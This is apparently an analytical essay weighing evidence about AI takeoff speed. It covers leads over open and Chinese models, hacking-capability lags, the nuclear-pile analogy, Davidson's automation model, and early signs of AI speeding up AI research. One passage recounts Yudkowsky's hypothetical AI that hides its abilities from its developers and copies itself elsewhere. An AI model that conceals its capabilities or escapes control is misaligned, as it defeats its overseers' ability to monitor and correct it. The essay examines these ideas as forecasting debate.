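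Chinese models were further behind. Epoch AI found that since 2023 they had trailed American models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every model to lead the index in that time was American.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open models lag closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take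 a human expert about 20 hours.

| Models and measure | Period | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, Epoch's index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models, Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Chinese models, Epoch's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open models, AISI's hacking tests | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
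| Open models, AISI's hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open models, Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two rows use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown again.

All of these figures measure how long an open model took to match an older closed model, and the frontier may have moved a long way since that closed model came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed, and that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

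### Lead time multiplied by the rate of progress

A lead of four months sounds short, but how much it matters depends on how fast AI is improving:

**Capability gap = lead time × rate of progress**

At the recent pace of about 15 index points a year, a developer four months ahead has a lead of 5 points:

**15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5 points**

At ten times that rate, the same four months are worth 50:

**150 × 4 ÷ 12 = 50 points**

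GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, so 50 points is more than the entire gain of about 40 points between them. With an average lag of seven months, Chinese developers would be 88 points behind.

The gap could also open without any change in lead times. Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast for any developer whose AI reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there four months before its rival. The table gives each developer's score relative to that level.

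| Months after the leader reaches the level | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | −3.75 | 16.25 |
| 2 | 25 | −2.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

The rival reaches every score exactly four months after the leader, both before and after the acceleration, so the lead time stays the same while the gap in scores grows tenfold. Short leads at today's pace therefore do not rule out large gaps later. This example does not show whether AI research will speed up that much.

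To keep the gap at 5 points, the rival would have to cut its lag from four months to 12 days. Faster progress might shorten lags somewhat, since a follower can also use AI in its research. Lead times did fall after GPT-4, while the index began to rise almost twice as fast. But GPT-4 is a single case, and Epoch's estimates of the open-model lag rose slightly over the same years. There is no good evidence that followers speed up in proportion to the leader.

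The formula also leaves out what a lead of a given size would let the leader do. Nobody knows how many points would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. It might take more than 50, or as few as 5 if Yudkowsky is right about thresholds. His example was AlphaFold 2, which was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures, while the first AlphaFold was not.

### Whether followers would stay close

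Followers learn from the models that leaders release. They can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*, and they also learn from a release which results are possible. Rivals could do neither if a leader kept its best system private. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from lead times, because nearly all of the record comes from companies that were selling their models.

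The history of reasoning models suggests that followers have other advantages too. The main ideas behind o1 were already public, and one day after DeepSeek released R1, Google released a reasoning model that scored slightly above o1-preview. But this can't show how long rivals would have taken to catch up if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

Public scores also hide how long developers keep a finished model to themselves. The real lead can be longer or shorter than the public one:

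**Real lead = public lead + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back**

If the leader waits five months before release and the follower waits one, a four-month lead in public releases means an eight-month lead in development. Delays this long are realistic. OpenAI previewed o3 117 days before releasing it, though the released version was a different model. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, which may make the measured gap too small. Companies normally have a reason to avoid long delays, since they may lose customers to a rival, but that reason would weaken if a model became more valuable for internal research than for sale.

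In 2021, Yudkowsky described an extreme scenario in which DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, then sets it to work on improving itself. The staff get excited, give it ten times the computing power, and decide not to tell an outsider. The resulting AI hides its abilities and copies itself elsewhere. No public benchmark would record any of this until it was too late, so the scenario is hard to test, but that is not evidence that it is likely.

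A model can match a leader's benchmark score without matching its ability. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro's standing depended heavily on the task. It matched Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of five months earlier, on short hacking tasks, but on the long network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led in hacking even when new.

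However, the lag is still months rather than years on tests that are harder to target. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in its own evaluations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result, since those models were only weeks or months older than GLM-5.2.

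Followers have so far managed with much less computing power than leaders, which is relevant to the last objection, that computing power may become concentrated in one or two companies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro used less than half as much training compute as GPT-4 and about a seventh as much as GPT-5. It scored within a point of GPT-5, eight and a half months later. Having the most compute didn't guarantee the lead either. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because neither model's developer has published its training compute.

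These comparisons cover the compute needed to train one model. If AI systems did most of the research, a company with seven times as much compute could also run seven times as many AI researchers. Yudkowsky thought a striking result might persuade one company's board to invest heavily before others saw a reason to. Christiano would answer that in a field this valuable, rivals are already investing heavily.

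### What the short leads count against

Hanson expected any leading system to have a rival nearly as good. That expectation has held up much better since 2021, when Yudkowsky said events had refuted it. GPT-4 had no equal for almost a year, but no later leading model went more than about seven months without a match from another developer, and half had one within three months.

The record also counts against the idea that a new method alone gives its inventor a lasting lead, since o1 put OpenAI ahead for months rather than years.

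Leading developers had close rivals, as Christiano's view predicted, and this is some evidence for it. The evidence is limited because Yudkowsky's main claim is about AI that can greatly accelerate its own improvement, which no developer had in these years. But anyone who still expects one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage now needs a specific reason to think its lead would matter more, or last longer, than the leads since GPT-4. The two most plausible reasons are much faster progress and much greater secrecy.

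## What a smooth record can and cannot show about jumps near human level

The scores and lead times since GPT-4 come from years in which people still did most of the work of improving AI. Three premises connect that record to a forecast about human-level AI:

1. Benchmark progress has been continuous.
2. Benchmarks track the abilities that matter.
3. The process behind that progress will still operate near human level.

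If all three are true, we have no particular reason to expect a jump near human level. Christiano doesn't hold the third premise in its simplest form, because he expects AI to take over AI research and speed it up. He claims only that the handover will be gradual.

### How continuous the record was

On Epoch AI's index, o1-preview was probably a jump equal to five to nine months of progress, which was a smaller change than the lasting acceleration in 2024. Scores on some individual tests jumped by several years' worth of progress. The first premise is therefore roughly true of AI's average performance but false of some specific abilities.

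Some critics share Yudkowsky's suspicion that people can always find a measure that looks smooth in hindsight. One commenter granted that a graph of DeepMind's Go programs from 2014 to 2018 would have looked continuous, even though everyone outside the team saw a few sudden events. The commenter thought this made Christiano's view useless.

The best protection is to choose the measure before the result comes in. People have done this with mixed results. GPT-4 matched the curves OpenAI had predicted for it, while Minerva scored far above the forecasts on MATH. Epoch AI's index is a partial substitute for choosing in advance, because its method doesn't use release dates.

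A continuous record can also be a poor guide to what comes next. Another commenter expects the first version of an important new idea to be only slightly better than existing methods, because many details still need work, and then to improve faster than they did. In that case, the frontier never jumps and progress looks gradual on almost every date, but a forecaster who extends the old trend past the idea's arrival will be wrong. The acceleration of 2024 fits this description fairly well.

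### How much a smooth record should change anyone's mind

A smooth record favours continuity only as far as the rival view made smoothness less likely:

**New odds = old odds × (chance of a smooth record if progress is continuous ÷ chance of a smooth record on the rival view)**

Suppose a reader starts with equal confidence in the continuous and discontinuous views, and a smooth record had a 90% chance under the continuous view. The table compares two versions of the discontinuous view.

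| | Rival gave smoothness 80% | Rival gave smoothness 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 | 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 |
| Evidence for continuity | 0.17 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Reader's confidence in continuity after a smooth record | 53% | 75% |
| Reader's confidence in continuity after a rough record | 33% | 12.5% |

Yudkowsky belongs nearer the first column. In 2021 he was willing to assume that existing trends would continue, and he expected the sudden change to come after a threshold that no system has reached. The olympiad bet was nominally worth one bit of evidence to him, which would outweigh a smooth record in the first column but not in the second. Someone who had expected benchmarks to jump above trend every few months belongs in the second column and should have changed their mind substantially.

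The same few companies' models set the records on most benchmarks, so five smooth graphs are far from five independent observations. Treating them as independent can greatly overstate the evidence, because it raises the ratio from 1.125 to 1.125⁵ = 1.8 in the first case and from 3 to 3⁵ = 243 in the second.

A reader may also be unsure which version of the rival view is right. If they give each version equal weight, the probability of a smooth record under the rival view is 55%, and observing one raises confidence in continuity from 50% to 62%. The version that made smoothness more likely then has 73% of the rival view's remaining weight. A second smooth period would therefore be weaker evidence for continuity, with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, down from 1.64 for the first. Each further smooth period would shift more of the rival view's weight to the version in which benchmarks don't signal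 a coming jump.

### Scores and the abilities that matter

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is almost worthless. Such a car could be very valuable in a new city built for it and fenced off from other traffic, so its economic value could jump without any change in how it drives.

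Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still really dumb, and that gradual improvement would fix this. Coding assistants have since supported his view by becoming valuable long before they could replace a programmer.

The second premise is weaker for work that people can't easily check or divide into short tasks. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an AI founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. Groups of people have built such companies, but AI systems in 2025 could do only parts of the work, and people had to step in repeatedly to keep the project on track. AI systems could get better at every part for years before one could run the whole project alone.

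Christiano's answer was to measure the important ability directly. For takeoff, that is the ability to advance AI further without human input, and he expected any reasonable measure of it to improve continuously. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking *Homo erectus* for early signs of global warming. He doubted that anyone could draw a meaningful graph of AI progress.

Even a good measure of AI research ability might not track other abilities. Reed (2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*) points out that the industry has converged on coding and AI research as its targets, and questions whether general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. If Reed is right, progress on the tests that developers care about most could overstate progress elsewhere. A sudden advance in AI research could also leave other abilities behind, which would make it less dangerous than Yudkowsky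 expects.

### The reactor analogy

The main argument against the third premise concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the methods used to build AI, so that progress leads to further progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the supposed threshold: some systems would find a few improvements to their own design and then stop, while slightly better ones would keep finding more.

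Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where a single pile of uranium does little as people add material to it, then starts a chain reaction once it reaches a critical mass. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the analogy is not about how much more powerful nuclear weapons were than earlier explosives.

The behaviour of the pile depends on its *multiplication factor*, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* generations:

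**Output = starting output × kⁿ**

After 5,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks output to 0.7% of its starting level, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 150-fold. The two factors differ by only 0.2%, and a graph of the factor itself would show nothing unusual between them.

The reaction can also change its own conditions. Enrico Fermi, who ran the first pile in Chicago in 1942, kept its power very low, with a factor of 1.0006. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, asks what would have happened if some unknown effect had raised the factor to 1.02 before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium. Over 500 generations, a factor of 1.0006 increases output by about a third, while a factor of 1.02 increases it 20,000-fold. Physicists met a surprise of this kind in the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, when a form of lithium they had thought inert reacted.

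One commenter objected that the analogy mixes up the amount of uranium, which sets the multiplication factor, and the number of neutrons, which grows explosively. In the simplest picture of a self-improving AI, intelligence both sets the factor and grows. The commenter thought fire was a better comparison, since a fire either has enough heat to sustain itself or goes out. With this correction there is still a threshold, but the factor would not stay fixed. It could rise as the AI got better at research, or fall as the easy improvements ran out.

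### What an observer would see below the threshold

A chain reaction just below the threshold is not inert. Suppose that each improvement to AI lets AI systems find further improvements worth a fraction *r* of the first, and that those lead to more in the same proportion. The total is:

**Total progress = progress people make directly ÷ (1 − r)**

| r | Progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|
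| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Self-sustaining |

In this simple model, AI research would become several times faster before it could sustain itself. That speedup would give some warning to anyone who knew how fast people would have progressed without AI. METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI caused all of that increase, *r* would be near 0.5, but nobody has established that it did.

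The length of the warning depends on how quickly *r* rises. Suppose it starts at 0.5. If it rises by 0.1 a year, it reaches the threshold in five years. If a new model arrives every four months and each adds 0.3, progress with the first model is five times as fast as with people alone, and the second model crosses the threshold after eight months. Follow-on improvements also take time to find and test, so measured progress would lag behind *r*. A smooth benchmark record from before AI did much research cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

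### Christiano's reply: mediocre self-improvement comes first

Christiano argued that weaker self-improving systems would exist first and would take over AI research only when they could match the speed of human research. If people double the quality of AI about once a year, AI would become the main source of progress when it could also double it in about a year. He saw no reason for AI to contribute nothing until it could double its own ability in ten seconds. After that, he thought successive doublings might take six months, then three, and so on.

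Yudkowsky answered that "first" might mean only a month earlier. Humans went from mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. He also asked when human ancestors had been as fast as evolution, and implied that nobody watching would have identified that moment.

Cotra compared the two views by how long an AI system would need to complete a full takeoff without human help. Weak systems could never do it. She thought Yudkowsky expected the first systems that could do it to need a fairly short time, while Christiano expected them to need a long time and later systems to need less and less. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

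His rough guess was that the time needed would halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate the slower system would come about 13 years before the faster one. AI's own contribution would shorten this gap, but it would have to shorten it enormously to produce the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky describes.

The shape of the curve after AI takes over depends on how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which presents models by the philosopher Toby Ord, begins with the equation for exponential growth, in which the rate of change of ability *A* is proportional to *A*. Adding an exponent *p* gives a wider family:

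**dA/dt = k × Aᵖ**

Here *k* is a constant that sets the speed. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three depend on *p*:

| p | First four doublings, in months | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Linear |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Faster than exponential |

The last row has the same pattern as Christiano's forecast. If the pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years, so some physical limit would have to stop it. None of the three curves contains a step. An observer who had seen only part of the first doubling might have trouble telling them apart if the scores were noisy.

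*Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will limit the feedback and keep the trend closer to linear than exponential. As developers add more agents and computing power, more of the work is lost or repeated.

Christiano also allowed an important exception to his view. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started to. AI would keep improving without affecting research, and then the effect of those improvements would arrive all at once.

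### Davidson's model: a fast takeoff without a jump

Tom Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report measures takeoff from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. With every input changing smoothly, he expected this to take about three years, and superintelligence to follow one to twelve months later.

The estimate begins with *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all tasks would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. In his median scenario, effective compute initially grows about tenfold a year, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. Growth then speeds up as investors spend more on increasingly impressive AI and AI does a growing share of the research.

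A worked example shows why he expected the second effect to be so strong:

1. About 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling.
2. Further doublings get harder. By the time AI reaches human level, one might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A tenth of the computing power that trained a human-level AI in four months could run about 100 million copies.
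4. If each copy works as fast as a person, together they do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. The example allows roughly a month.

Copies of an AI might still have to wait for experiments, new chips or human decisions. Davidson represented such bottlenecks with a parameter, ρ, from a standard economic formula for replacing workers with machines, and set it at −0.5. In a simplified version, all research tasks count equally, and people continue to do a share *s* of them at the old speed. Even unlimited AI labour on the other tasks could then speed up research only this much:

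**Maximum speed-up = s^(1/ρ) = 1 ÷ s²**

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

AI could take over tasks at a steady rate and still have little effect on the speed of research until it could do most of them. This possibility is the best argument against inferring a slow takeoff from a smooth record. It also counts against the view that a fast takeoff requires a sudden discovery.

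The three-year figure is rough. The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, many of them educated guesses, and the explosion disappears if bottlenecks are severe enough or extra researchers add too little. Davidson also expected the surge in AI investment to begin around 2034, which soon looked much too late.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) later studied the feedback in more detail in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Better technology in one area of research helps other areas, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years.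 Bottlenecks did not change the result if automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

### Byrnes's argument: a different kind of AI

All of this assumes that future AI will develop from the systems that set today's records. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them, and that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI whose learning methods resemble the brain's.

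Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It uses more or less the same learning method throughout, and humans invented farming, science and computers with one brain design, without evolution adapting it to each. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that someone who found it would need little extra work to reach superintelligence. He guesses this would take zero to 30 person-years of work, and zero to two calendar years, after the new AI first does anything impressive.

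Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go, so it would look unimpressive for most of its development. Language models would keep the records on ordinary benchmarks until shortly before the new AI overtook them. He also expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 used, so a small group could build such an AI. In his account, the takeoff is sharp even if the AI never works on its own design.

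Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come earlier. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and that the proof may still turn out to be simple.

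A long comment under his post gives a better reply, which is that people will have a worse version of the method before they have the complete one. They can combine this version with language models or train it partly by imitation, and it will probably work first on a huge cluster of computers. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The commenter also estimates that even AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computation for strongly superhuman play as for skilled human play.

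Byrnes had already argued that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to remove but still lets the AI do impressive things in the meantime, and he could not think of one. The commenter proposed efficiency, since the first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match the best experts, and closing that gap would take time.

The history of o1 gives the commenter some support, because developers added the new training method to existing language models and its first version was only months ahead on the index. But because o1 extended language models, it is a weak test of what would happen with an entirely different design. The smooth scores of language models are even weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, with a likelihood ratio close to one, because he would expect them too. Language models could prove him wrong by running a large project, such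 as the billion-dollar company in his example, without human help.

### Evidence of feedback in 2026

If AI starts to accelerate its own development, the first signs should appear inside AI companies. METR (2026) published a note by two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that presents several simple models of how AI could speed up AI research. The two wrote that AI's abilities had grown rapidly for five years and that they wanted to know whether to expect progress to accelerate. They also complained that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" with very different meanings.

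The choice of meaning matters a great deal here. If it includes any AI that helps people build the next AI, it has already begun. If it means a process that keeps accelerating without people, there is no evidence of it. To tell feedback from progress that is fast for other reasons, one would have to know:

- how much AI speeds up research
- how much of each improvement carries over to the next model
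- how long each cycle takes
- how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

OpenAI has published one indirect measure, a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Spending was near zero in February 2026, about $50 in April and $150 in June. It stayed almost flat into July and rose to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

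Whether this looks like a step depends on the scale. From April to June, spending rose by about $50 a month, and the August figure was around six months ahead of that linear trend. But spending also tripled over those two months, and if it had kept tripling every two months, it would have reached $600 to $700 by late August anyway. On that exponential scale, the rise was a return to trend after a pause.

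Spending is also a poor measure of progress. A more expensive model raises spending even if researchers achieve no more than before, and agents can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. Naam's report of slow progress on real tasks inside OpenAI is another reason for caution.

In the available comparison for Anthropic, Anterola and colleagues put progress for Claude Mythos Preview at 2.66 times the earlier rate. The comparison covers only one interval between two models and does not separate AI's contribution from the effects of more computing power or better human ideas.

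Outside observers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account of AI speeding up its work. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". The business professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in the account, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

The evidence so far supports Christiano on one point, that weaker systems would come first, because AI began to help with AI research while it was still far from able to do all of it. Yudkowsky never denied this point. It is still unclear how quickly AI goes from helping with the research to being able to continue it alone, and a rise in spending over seven months is little evidence about that.

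### What the disputants and observers now think

Most specialists seem to have taken the record as confirming predictions of continuous takeoff. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many regard the old scenario of a sudden takeoff by a small group as extremely unlikely or "already falsified". He notes that Christiano counts Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group, rather than a large industry, would bring about takeoff as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. Byrnes still shares that expectation.

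Large companies have built every leading model since GPT-4, which is evidence against the idea that a small group would reach human-level AI first. But it does not test Yudkowsky's claim about what happens after a threshold, so "already falsified" is too strong. He has not withdrawn that claim, and the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, still uses Fermi's pile to explain the danger.

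Christiano became more confident that progress would be continuous but less confident that it would be slow. In "Takeoff speeds" he gave a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by his output-doubling definition, and in a later comment he raised this to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put the chance of sudden leaps of the kind Rob Bensinger had compared to teleportation at below 10% and falling.

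Other observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events. After OpenAI previewed o3, one commentator wrote that the world was already in the early stages of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Another replied that recent progress made a fast takeoff more likely, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has too little time to spread through the economy and double its output first.

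Christiano thought the outcome might depend on how much revenue AI generates before it transforms the economy. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.
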